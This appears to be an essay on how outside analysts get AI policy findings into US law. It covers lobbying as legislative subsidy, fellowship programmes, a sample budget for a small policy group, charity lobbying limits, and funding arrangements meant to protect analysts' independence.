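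The analyst first needs time. Writing the test questions and checking the answers against each state's law might take three months, and she doesn't yet have a finding to show a funder.

To show that real claimants got wrong answers, she also needs the version of the model that the states use, or its logs. Anyone can test the company's public model, but the states' version has extra instructions and documents. Only the company and the states can give her that version or the logs.

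The analyst then has to write a short memo. A 40-page report may convince other researchers, but a congressional aide wants two pages on what is wrong, how many people it harms, what the law should say and who will object. TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in Congress, gives its new fellows a workshop on writing such memos (TechCongress, 2026).

The aide won't read even two pages from a stranger if enough other memos are waiting, so the analyst needs an introduction from someone the aide trusts. Companies can arrange their own introductions. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. Universities can do something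 similar. A letter in a filing with the House Committee on Ethics (2026) invites a committee aide to an MIT seminar on AI. An analyst without an institution has to rely on acquaintances, perhaps a legal aid lawyer in the member's district.

If the aide is interested, she will ask for legislative language. To turn "States should test their chatbots" into a law, someone has to define the systems, say who tests them and how often, and decide what happens to a state that fails. That takes a lawyer who knows the existing welfare statute.

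Months later, the committee takes up the bill. The company says that testing would cost each state $2 million, and the aide wants to know by five o'clock whether this is true. If the analyst is busy with paid work for someone else, the committee may drop the clause. Aides have a lot to keep up with. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that a draft federal framework released in June 2026 ran to almost 270 pages, and that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills this year.

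Finally, she has to stay involved. If Congress passes the clause, an agency still has to write the rule, which can take years. The aide may have left by then, and the company's lawyers will be commenting on the agency's draft.

If the analyst has a 70% chance of getting past each of these seven obstacles, and the chances are independent, she will get her rule about 8% of the time. At 90% each, she will get it about 48% of the time. A group that does excellent research but has nobody to answer the phone may therefore gain more from hiring someone to answer it than from improving its research.

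### Helping legislators who already agree

The analyst will do best to start with an office that already cares about claimants, according to the theory in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006). Earlier theories held that lobbyists buy votes with campaign donations or change legislators' minds with information. Neither theory explained why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who agree with them. The donations also looked too small to buy much. One careful study estimated that farm groups gave a legislator only about $180 extra during debate on the 1985 farm bill.

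Hall and Deardorff explain lobbying as a subsidy to legislators, who care about more subjects than they have time for. Lobbyists give their allies research, news of what other legislators are planning, and labour, so that those allies can do more of what they already wanted to do.

The theory uses economists' model of consumer choice, and a few invented numbers show how it works. Suppose an aide works 40 hours a week and always gives a tenth of her office's effort to AI, or four hours. An analyst writes a speech that saves her two hours. The office now has the equivalent of 42 hours of work to share out and gives a tenth of that, 4.2 hours, to AI. Nearly all the time the analyst saved goes to other subjects. In an office that gives half its effort to AI, the same speech raises AI work from 20 hours to 21, five times the gain. The theory therefore implies that lobbyists should help their strongest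 allies most.

Analysts can do better by offering help that the office can use only if it also does work of its own, which Hall and Deardorff compare to a matching grant. Suppose the analyst spends an hour on an amendment for every hour the first aide spends on it. If the aide still puts in her four hours, AI gets eight hours of work. Four hours of finished speeches would have raised the total to only 4.4.

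The theory also predicts that lobbyists will prefer allies who can get things done, such as committee leaders and members of the majority party. They will leave opponents alone and seldom approach undecided legislators, who might waste the help. Persuasion makes sense mainly when a legislator doesn't care much about the subject, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Hall and Deardorff built the theory to explain patterns that other researchers had already found, so those patterns can't independently test it.

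In another paper, Hall and Miler apply the idea to legislators who challenge what an agency is doing. Such challenges take a lot of work and bring a legislator little reward, so lobbyists can make them more likely by doing some of the work. If the agency wrote a weak rule, the analyst could prepare a list of questions for her ally to send.

Under this theory, an outside analyst doesn't need votes or campaign money to get a meeting if she can save a friendly office some work. Hall and Deardorff cite the political scientist Jeffrey Berry, who found that citizen groups' main advantage in Washington was a reputation for accurate research.

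But companies can afford to supply far more labour. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year and Google $16.5 million, according to Transformer, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Hall and Deardorff point out that legislators who accept such help may end up working mostly for the interests that can pay for it, even if no legislator is corrupt.

An analyst whose premises no legislator shares has a further problem, because she has nobody to subsidise. If the theory is right, funding a wider range of analysts will widen the advice Congress uses only to the extent that some member already leans their way. Analysts without such a member have to make somebody care first, usually through the press or constituents. Hall and Deardorff give the example of a campaign that teaches parents how air pollution affects children with asthma. The campaign may not change any firm opinions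 in Congress, but supporters of clean air will work harder, opponents will go quieter and a few undecided members may switch.

### Does advice change policy?

It is hard to tell how often advice changes a rule, because an agency that adopts a commenter's proposal may have planned to do so anyway. The study of 854 federal rules suggests that such influence is uncommon, since agencies usually didn't change the binding text even when they cited a comment.

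Who comments seems to matter too. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules as businesses wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. Businesses may have more power over agencies, or they may send more detailed comments that officials can use. If detail is the reason, outsiders could close some of the gap by hiring lawyers and economists.

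Hearings rarely lead directly to legislation. Even the House's long inquiry into Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, with its well-prepared hearing in 2020, produced little law. Members introduced several bills to restrain the companies, but only minor measures on merger fees and state lawsuits had passed by the time the next Congress ended in January 2023. Witnesses may also have less effect than they hope. Hall and Deardorff quote an earlier researcher who observed that "most members of Congress hear what they want to hear".

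Think tanks often say they influence policy. Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming White House action on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The timing fits, since the Biden administration issued both that month. But "informed" could mean that officials relied on the analyses or merely read them. Matheny had worked in the Biden White House before joining RAND, so his contacts may have mattered as much as the analyses.

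Most lobbying fails, whoever does it. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). On most of them, policy was the same four years later, and the side with more money didn't reliably win. A funder who expects every two-year grant to produce a new rule will usually be disappointed, even if the group it funds is good.

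### Programmes that lend people, lawyers and computers

Few analysts can supply everything on their own, and several kinds of institution lend what they lack. Placement programmes pay specialists to work inside government. The two best known for AI in the United States are Horizon and TechCongress. These are their main terms:

| | TechCongress | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placements | Congress | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks |
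| Yearly pay, early career | $73,500 | $78,000 |
| Yearly pay, more experienced | $96,720 | $130,000, or $190,000 and above |
| First term | 11 or 13 months | 6 or 12 months |
| Yearly spending | About $2.9 million | About $5.2 million |

The pay and terms come from TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* and *Application & Fellowship Resources*, and from Binghamton University. The spending figures come from Impala's *TECHCONGRESS FOUNDATION* and Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Impala and Grantable are websites that collect American charities' financial data.

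TechCongress had 16 new fellows in January 2026. If it still spends about what it did in 2024, each fellow costs roughly $180,000, nearly twice the higher stipend, because the programme also recruits, trains and places them. It has placed more than 130 fellows, split equally between the parties, and counts 35 former fellows now on congressional staffs. It tells applicants that passing a law during a fellowship is "honestly rare". It expects about a third of fellows to stay in government, a third to join think tanks or civil society groups, and a third to take policy jobs in industry, so some of the expertise that donors pay for ends up with companies.

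Other fellowships support people who want to stay outside government, but they pay less. Tech Policy Press gives independent writers and researchers $10,000 for a year-long, part-time fellowship. It chose ten fellows for 2026 (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*), and their stipends together total less than one ordinary Horizon fellow's salary. A fellow can write what she likes but needs another income. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, instead trains conservative congressional and administration staff in AI policy. Its director of AI policy, Samuel Hammond, says aides come to him knowing only that "my boss wants to do something on AI".

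University law clinics, where students work on real cases under a professor's supervision, offer legal help that is usually free. American copyright law forbids people to break the digital locks on software, sometimes even to look for flaws. A clinic at the University of Colorado represented two computer scientists, Ed Felten and Alex Halderman, who asked for more freedom to do such research, and in 2018 the Librarian of Congress broadened an existing exemption for it. Researchers later requested a similar exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other faults. The request failed in 2024, largely because the Copyright Office thought the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which a clinic can't change by winning a copyright exemption.

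Public schemes can lend researchers computing power. In 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot in January 2024, supported partly by donations of computing and other help from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a scheme helps analysts run large experiments on open models, but it wouldn't give the analyst in the welfare case access to the states' chatbot or its logs.

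### The case against privately funded placements

Critics of placement programmes object to private donors paying people who work on public policy. Lazzaro (2023) summarised a *Politico* investigation that found Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported that Microsoft and other large technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a science non-profit. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls Horizon's placements a conflict of interest because its fellows may work on policies that matter to its funders.

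Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and lets host offices direct fellows' work. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls on AI chips, which many effective altruists support. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

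The newspaper's main example is Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. Even if the fellow did, Banks may already have wanted the bill. Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests that influence normally works this way, with extra staff help determining which of a senator's many aims gets attention. A donor could therefore affect policy by paying for specialists in AI rather than, say, housing, even without choosing a fellow who shares its views.

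The donors are hard to identify. Grantable lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave 39% of this, and another 58% came from National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to one of these charities and later recommends where it should go, and the public tax return names the charity instead of the donor. The formula for the effective number of funders gives 3.6, but the true number could be lower if one person used several of these funds, or much higher if hundreds of people used them.

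TechCongress requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, covering their own and their partners' finances. The rule applies to the fellows, so it wouldn't stop a donor with an interest in AI policy from funding the programme.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likes these fellowships but asks why Congress doesn't hire the specialists itself. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a replacement would cost closer to $100 million. Since 2019, Congress has partly filled the gap by expanding a technology team at its audit agency from 49 people to over 100. Until it does more, banning privately funded fellowships would leave many offices with only lobbyists to ask.

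### A budget for three people

The table is an illustration of what a small policy group in Washington might spend in a year. It uses Horizon's pay and benefits, since a group that wants such people has to compete with Horizon and its hosts:

| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Director | $190,000 | Horizon senior fellow |
| Researcher | $130,000 | Horizon fellow |
| Junior researcher | $78,000 | Horizon junior fellow |
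| Benefits | $51,000 | Horizon, $17,000 each |
| Training | $9,000 | Horizon, $3,000 each |
| Payroll taxes | $30,000 | Federal rates |
| Office | $36,000 | Assumption |
| Lawyer, accountant and insurance | $40,000 | Assumption |
| AI models and computing | $20,000 | Assumption |
| Travel and events | $16,000 | Assumption |
| Total | $600,000 | |

Staff account for more than 80% of the total, so the choice of salaries matters more than errors in the other assumptions. At TechCongress's rates, with one mid-career and two early-career employees, the same group would cost about $435,000. Even at the higher of the two pay rates, Meta's lobbying budget would pay for more than 40 such groups.

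The group could probably cover one subject well. It couldn't assign someone to every AI bill in Congress, let alone in state legislatures, and it would lose most of its contacts if the director left.

### Evidence that costs more

The budget leaves almost nothing for research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about what keeps them from doing more of this research, and interviewed 17 of them. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect), lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of money 2.3, difficulty finding participants 1.8 and worries about career damage 0.9.

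One interviewee had planned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but lost the grant that would have paid for it. Another said that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, presumably excluding salaries. Both figures are individual estimates and may not be typical. Two others said that their laboratories gave them enough money. Still, adding one $300,000 study would increase the three-person group's budget by half.

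In the welfare case, analysts could run a cheap study by sending the chatbot thousands of questions and counting the wrong answers. It would cost more to find claimants who had received wrong answers and ask what happened next. Some may have missed a deadline and lost their benefits, while others noticed the mistake and called the office. If analysts can afford only the cheap study, officials will learn how often a model is wrong but little about how its mistakes affect people. This puts analysts who start from the experience of those people, a common approach in AI ethics, at a disadvantage to those who can make their case by testing a model.

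The imbalance has causes besides cost. Technical researchers saw less advantage in human studies than social researchers did, and Bo and colleagues heard from students whose supervisors had discouraged such work. But researchers in every discipline did human studies less often than they thought would be useful. One policy manager said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". Most of the survey's participants came through a single conference, and the people who agreed to an interview probably liked human studies more than most, so the enthusiasm may be exaggerated.

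Small non-profits also tend to lack an ethics board to approve studies of people. The same policy manager works around this by paying for student fellowships at universities, which have such boards. A three-person group could do the same, but it would have to work to the university's timetable.

### Core funding and project grants

Core funding, which a group can spend on any of its work, suits most of the steps between a finding and a rule better than project grants do. A foundation might give a group $120,000 to write a report on chatbots in welfare offices. If a legislative committee takes up a bill on liability while the staff are writing the report, they can't drop it to help. If another committee asks about a bill on chatbots a year after the report comes out, no grant pays for the staff's time to answer.

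TechCongress has received core grants from at least two foundations. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists a 2026 grant of $450,000 over 40 months, and the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2024) lists one of $250,000 over two years. These come to $135,000 and $125,000 a year, so the three-person group would need four or five grants of that size. If the director spent three weeks a year winning, renewing and reporting on each one, fundraising would take about a quarter of her time.

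Project grants let a foundation support one useful study by a group whose other work it dislikes, and they give a new group a way to prove itself. They can also protect a group's independence, because a group with eight small projects from eight funders can risk annoying one of them, while a group with a single large core grant may close if the funder doesn't renew it. The director of the three-person group would probably want core grants from several foundations to cover salaries, and project grants for anything as expensive as a study with human participants.

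### How much lobbying a charity may do

Core funding has another advantage under American law. A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but a charity can generally use core funding for any of its lawful work, including some lobbying.

Most American think tanks and research groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. Such a charity may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what it does. Because that phrase is vague, the law lets most charities choose a numerical limit instead. They may spend on lobbying up to:

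- 20% of the first $500,000 of their spending on charitable purposes
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, until the limit reaches $1 million

If all of the three-person group's $600,000 counted in calculating its lobbying limit, it could spend $115,000 on lobbying, of which at most a quarter, $28,750, could be spent urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that uses this method can't spend more than $1 million on lobbying, however large it is, but a company has no such limit.

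The limits are looser than they sound, because "lobbying" here means trying to influence legislation. Comments on an agency's proposed rule generally don't count. Nor does advice that a committee has requested in writing, or a study that sets out the facts fully and fairly, even if the study reaches a conclusion about a bill. In the welfare case, the tests, the report and the comments to the agency would not count toward the limit. The draft clause and the meetings to promote it usually would, unless the committee had requested them. A group that wants to lobby without limit can register under section 501(c)(4) instead, but its donors can't deduct their gifts, and many foundations are reluctant to fund it.

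England and Wales set no percentage limit on how much a charity can campaign. The regulator, the Charity Commission, lets a charity campaign to change a law if this furthers its charitable purpose. The charity can put all its resources into the campaign, but only temporarily, and it may not support a political party. An organisation that exists to change a particular law can't be a charity. A London charity that studied AI in welfare offices could therefore spend a whole year on one bill and then return to research, while its American counterpart could spend only about a fifth of its budget on lobbying.

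## Funding arrangements that could protect independent voices

Charities can campaign only within legal limits, and only if their donors give them enough money to do it. A funding arrangement that protects an outside analyst has to help her find someone who will pay for work they may disagree with, and make the money hard to take away after she publishes something unwelcome.

| Arrangement | Who chooses recipients | Who can withdraw the money | Main running cost | Remaining bias |
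| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several donors, each with a capped share | Each donor | Each donor, but only its own share | Several applications and reports for every group | Donors may think alike |
| One donor with separate decision-makers | People the donor appoints | The donor | Duplicate reviews | The donor picks the people |
| Pooled fund | The fund's board or staff | Contributors, when they renew | Staff | A taste for projects nobody objects to |
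| Regranting | Individuals with their own budgets | Donors, between rounds | A fee, often 5% | Individuals fund people they know |
| Partial lottery | Reviewers, then chance | The funder, between rounds | First-stage review | The reviewers' minimum standard |
| Endowment | The donor, once | Nobody | A very large first gift | Trustees choose their successors |
| Subscriptions | Readers | Any reader, at any renewal | Marketing and payment fees | Subjects that readers enjoy |
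| Government grants | Officials or expert reviewers | Ministers or the legislature | Long applications and audits | The governing party's priorities |
| Levy on AI companies | A board set up by law | The legislature | Collection and staff | Whoever appoints the board |

### Capping each donor's share

A group that gets no more than half its income from any one donor has some chance of surviving if that donor stops giving. But the groups in a field can't all stay within that limit if one donor provides most of the field's money.

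The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders, gives rough figures for 2025 of $400 million from Coefficient Giving and about $154 million from everyone else it lists. Coefficient's share was about 72%, much higher than Coefficient's own figures implied, though those are less comparable. If every group had capped Coefficient's share of its budget at half and had no income beyond these grants, Coefficient could have given only $154 million, and the field would have had $308 million instead of $554 million. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient and about $780 million from the others. With those amounts, the same cap would cost the field only 12% of its money, so the rule is becoming more realistic.

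Donors can encourage this with matching pledges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, about 28% of the $34.3 million the fund recommended in 2025 would reach recipients only if they raised money elsewhere. The fund recommended $756,000 for GovAI, of which $696,000 was a matching pledge. Such pledges help groups that already have supporters more than they help unknown critics.

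### Dividing one donor's decisions

Tallinn doesn't choose the fund's grants alone. In 2025 he used 12 advisers, and the process went roughly like this:

1. Each adviser estimated how valuable each further dollar would be to an applicant.
2. Tallinn made similar estimates of how much money he would trust each adviser to direct.
3. Software used both sets of estimates to simulate how the money would be spent.
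4. The advisers argued and revised their estimates, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

Six advisers worked on a main track, three on a "freedom" track and three on a "fairness" track. The fairness advisers included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics.

| Track | Expected | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main | $6–12 million | $15.0 million |
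| Freedom | $2–4 million | $14.0 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |

A further $3.6 million was distributed according to the average of all 12 advisers' estimates. The fairness advisers were a quarter of the panel but directed 5% of the money. Tallinn may have trusted them less, or these advisers may have found fewer applicants they liked.

The separate tracks still seem to have mattered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, was due to receive $1.6 million, nearly all from the freedom track and only $46,000 from the main track. The fairness advisers alone recommended $170,000 for a Cornell laboratory that studies responsible AI. These figures may overstate how much the advisers disagreed, since an adviser has less reason to support a group that another adviser is already funding.

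In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who helped develop this software, opened a similar system to many donors. As *Lightcone Commons* explains, donors who like the same project share its cost. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second pays the rest. No donor can block another's grant, so an analyst needs the support of only one donor. Donors can leave until they lock in their choices. After that, they have two months to pay or face a permanent ban.

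The platform charges 5%, of which 2% goes to the evaluators whose advice the donors followed. Evaluators earn more when donors trust them, which gives them some reason to tell donors what they want to hear. The platform is new, but Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the main donors to its first round.

### Two funders or one twice the size

Some people in effective altruism argue that two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. A group can fold because one programme officer has doubts about it, and groups planning their work already ask what Coefficient will think of it. A scandal at a single large funder would also hurt everyone at once, as the collapse of FTX did on a smaller scale. No organisation is equally good at judging a first grant of $100,000 and a grant of $100 million.

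Suppose each funder has a 40% chance of turning down a good project. Adding a second funder that decides independently lowers the chance that the project fails to start from 40% to 16%.

The best objection to having more funders is that it raises the chance that at least one will back a harmful project. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one will is 19% with two funders and 65% with ten. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic funder decides for everyone. Supporters of a second funder like Coefficient Giving reply that a handful of large funders can warn one another about such projects, whereas a lone large funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

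The objection to having many funders is weaker for commentary than for hazardous research. A bad policy paper does limited damage because other analysts can rebut it, but nobody can undo a dangerous biology experiment.

There are also practical objections to a second large funder. It might hire its staff away from the first, and if they brought the same opinions, the 40% would hardly fall. Two funders also duplicate each other's work and may pay for the same thing twice. But a single funder may not grow fast enough to spend the new AI fortunes. The Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its present level of giving.

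### Donors who own the same shares

Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and many of the next large donors will be its founders and staff. If the share price halves, they will all have less to give in the same year.

Suppose n donors support a group equally, their giving varies by the same amount from year to year, and any two donors' giving has a correlation of ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if they always rise and fall together). The group's income is then as steady as if it had N unrelated donors:

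N = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten donors whose funding is uncorrelated count as ten independent donors. If the correlation between each pair is 0.8, they count as only about 1.2, and having a hundred such donors would barely raise that number. A donor can solve this problem by selling shares and giving several years' funding upfront in cash.

Cash doesn't make a company's shareholders more willing to fund its critics. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

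Donors with similar opinions can also leave good groups with nothing. If a hundred donors all think group A is slightly better than group B, and each gives only to A, B closes. One participant in *Dialogue on donation splitting* suggests that donors whose judgements are closely correlated should agree to give some of their money to B.

A foundation funded by an old car or oil fortune adds more independence than another Anthropic shareholder would. Even so, its endowment probably includes some AI shares, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet make up a large part of the American stock market.

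### Pooled funds, regrantors and lotteries

A pooled fund separates donors from recipients. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI give part of their money this way. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that manages other donors' giving, runs the pool and was to hire a small staff for it, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* reports that nine organisations, including the AI Now Institute, received $500,000 each in 2026. The pool therefore funds critics of the industry, though it has started with some well-known ones.

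Pooling donors' money doesn't add decision-makers. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, runs a fund that raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, or about $690 each, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. None of those donors could threaten a recipient by withdrawing, but Longview's staff decided where all the money went.

Regranting increases the number of people who decide what to fund. The non-profit Manifund, for example, gives individuals budgets to spend on projects they choose. Its *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 people, worth $5.1 million. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, was a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year when two Manifund regrantors gave it $38,000 between September 2023 and August 2024. This was its first outside funding. According to Manifund's *Regranting in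 2026*, the money let the founder spend less time on consulting, and ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff.

Manifund published a list of its successes while raising money, and the list leaves out the failures. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, concedes that some grants weren't good fits. Manifund is proudest of Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 in 2023 and later merged with another organisation, which won $160 million from Coefficient. This suggests that regrantors can find good projects early, but not that they support people Coefficient would never fund.

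Regrantors also come from a small circle. Manifund reported that the first ten for 2025 included employees of Google DeepMind, METR and Longview. One of them, Joel Becker, became a regrantor in 2023, joined METR in 2025 and now works at Anthropic.

A lottery can reach people outside such circles. Since 2022 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used one for small research grants. Its fellows check every application against a quality standard, and a random draw then selects the recipients from those that pass, about 60%. The grants are for £10,000, and rejected applicants accept the result more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

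The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70% after the academy began choosing award holders partly by lottery. More than 40 award holders are independent researchers. Researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award winners. Their share of awards stayed two points below their share of applications, so the lottery seems to have helped mainly by encouraging more of them to apply. The academy needs more time to judge the quality of the research.

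Other science funders rely less on chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, draws lots only to break ties, according to SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age*. A lottery is a poor way to renew a grant, because a policy group can't keep good staff if its survival depends on a draw every two years.

### Endowments and subscriptions

An endowment gives the strongest protection against an angry donor. In 1910 Andrew Carnegie gave $10 million to start the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which still publishes research today. But endowments are expensive. The three-person group in the earlier budget needs $600,000 a year. If it spent 4% of its endowment each year, a donor would have to give $15 million. An analyst with unfashionable views is unlikely to find such a donor. A cheaper option is a gift of $6 million to spend over ten years, which is longer than two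 presidential terms.

Nobody can make an endowed group close when it runs out of ideas. Its first trustees also usually choose their successors, so the founder's opinions can last for decades.

Subscriptions, by contrast, spread a group's income across many readers, so losing any one hardly matters. If readers pay $100 a year and fees take 13%, the same group needs about 6,900 of them. Consumer Reports, an American magazine founded in 1936, shows that readers can pay for independent testing. It takes no advertising and buys the cars and appliances it tests.

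The magazine's readers want to know which car to buy, but people on welfare can't choose which chatbot their state uses, and few would pay to read about it. A writer who depends on subscribers may also hesitate to disappoint them. If most subscribed because they fear AI, an article saying some danger was exaggerated could cost her money.

### Money from governments and companies

Governments can fund work that no donor or reader would support, but politicians can withdraw the money. Congress used to approve money for American public broadcasting two years ahead, partly to protect stations from political pressure. In July 2025 it took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation that distributed the money later closed.

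Research agencies face similar risks. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by 54.4% for 2026, according to EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), a report that strongly opposes the agency's new direction. Even if Congress rejects the cut, groups that rely on the agency have to prepare for it.

One possible model is the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution. HEI says on its website that it typically gets balanced funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor manufacturers. One committee of outside scientists oversees the research and a separate committee reviews the results, so the sponsors don't control the findings.

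The institute's best-known test came when industry groups and lawmakers questioned two studies linking fine particles in the air to early deaths. The government had used the studies to set air standards in 1997. HEI published a reanalysis in 2000 that confirmed the original findings, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Car makers had thus helped pay for work that supported stricter pollution rules.

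AI companies have a much smaller scheme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing just over $5 million, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The Forum is an industry body, and companies contribute voluntarily, so they can stop if they dislike the results.

A compulsory levy would remove that threat. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required listed companies to pay for a board that inspects their auditors. Italy charges drug companies 5% of what they spend on promotion to doctors and uses part of the money for independent trials. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, so a 0.1% levy would raise about $100 million a year, enough to fund more than 160 three-person groups.

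Under a levy on revenue, recipients would lose money if they persuaded the government to shrink the industry. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a fixed total and dividing it among the companies by size. They would still have to decide who appoints the board that spends the money. German public broadcasters, which households fund through a compulsory fee, have councils with members from churches, unions and other groups. In 2014 Germany's constitutional court ruled that politicians and others close to the state could hold at most a third of the council seats at one of these broadcasters. A similar limit for an AI board could also cover people close to the companies.

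### Separating research from campaigning

Leicht wants AI safety groups to specialise. Some would only report what leading scientists agree on, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Others would study policy without promoting it, and a third set would campaign. The campaigners would ally with different political groups, perhaps Christian conservatives, trade unions or people worried about national security.

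He thinks this would let groups take risks without endangering each other. A group that allied with displaced workers might put off security officials, but those officials could still listen to a separate group that shared their concerns. Researchers could stay neutral while campaigners were as blunt as they liked. For this to work, outsiders have to believe the groups are separate, so he wants the groups to disagree in public.

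Leicht also expects specialisation to bring in new donors. Few people fund AI safety as such, but many fund work on conservative policy, labour rights or national security.

Leicht accepts that organisations combining research and advocacy work well in some conditions. They can draw attention to a subject that politicians have ignored, or supply technical answers when the parties already agree on the aim, as the RAND Corporation did during the Cold War. Or they can give a party ideas, as the libertarian Cato Institute does on the American right and the Fabian Society on the British left. He thinks that AI has become too political for the first two roles, and that safety groups lack the clear political identity they need for the third.

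One of Leicht's readers replied that the movement should stay closely coordinated but present different public images. The reader suggested that a small group could look thoroughly conservative while its staff kept up their contacts on the other side. Leicht had already rejected such pretence as rarely believable. A journalist with a list of grants could also expose it quickly.

A better reason to keep the work together is that knowledge gets lost between organisations. When the congressional aide wants an answer about the welfare chatbot by five o'clock, the person who tested it can give the best one. Splitting the three-person group into three organisations would also add $460,000 a year to the earlier budget, for two more directors and two more sets of legal, accounting and insurance bills.

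The strongest argument is for separating panels that report scientific agreement from loud public campaigns, since each can damage the other. One organisation can more easily do both research and quiet briefings. But separate organisations with the same main donor will still look like one movement. Humans First drew suspicion for a link with effective altruists that was looser than a shared main donor.

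### Disclosure and conflict rules

Officials need to know who funds a group, whichever arrangement it uses. For example, the Center for AI Safety received nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The article points out that disclosing conflicts of interest is compulsory in drug research, but no regulator requires it in AI safety.

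Some groups have written their own rules on accepting money from AI companies and their employees, while others have none. In March 2026 Transformer found that Epoch AI accepted money from large AI companies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refused money from frontier AI companies and their employees. The Center for AI Safety and two other research groups had published no policy on donations from employees of frontier companies.

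Disclosure helps an official see where to look for bias, but it doesn't remove the bias or reveal what a donor declined to fund. It can even increase bias. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct enough for it. Keeping people with a conflict of interest off a project avoids this problem.

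Keeping a list of donors takes a small group little time. Ten working days a year, for example, would be about 1.5% of a three-person staff's time. Mistakes are easy to make, though. Transformer's article on donations from Anthropic's staff contained three disclosures about Transformer's funding, one of which had to be added after publication. Refusing money is a much bigger burden. A group with a $600,000 budget that turns down a $120,000 grant because of a conflict of interest loses a fifth of its income, while the same grant would be a very small share of a large think tank's income.

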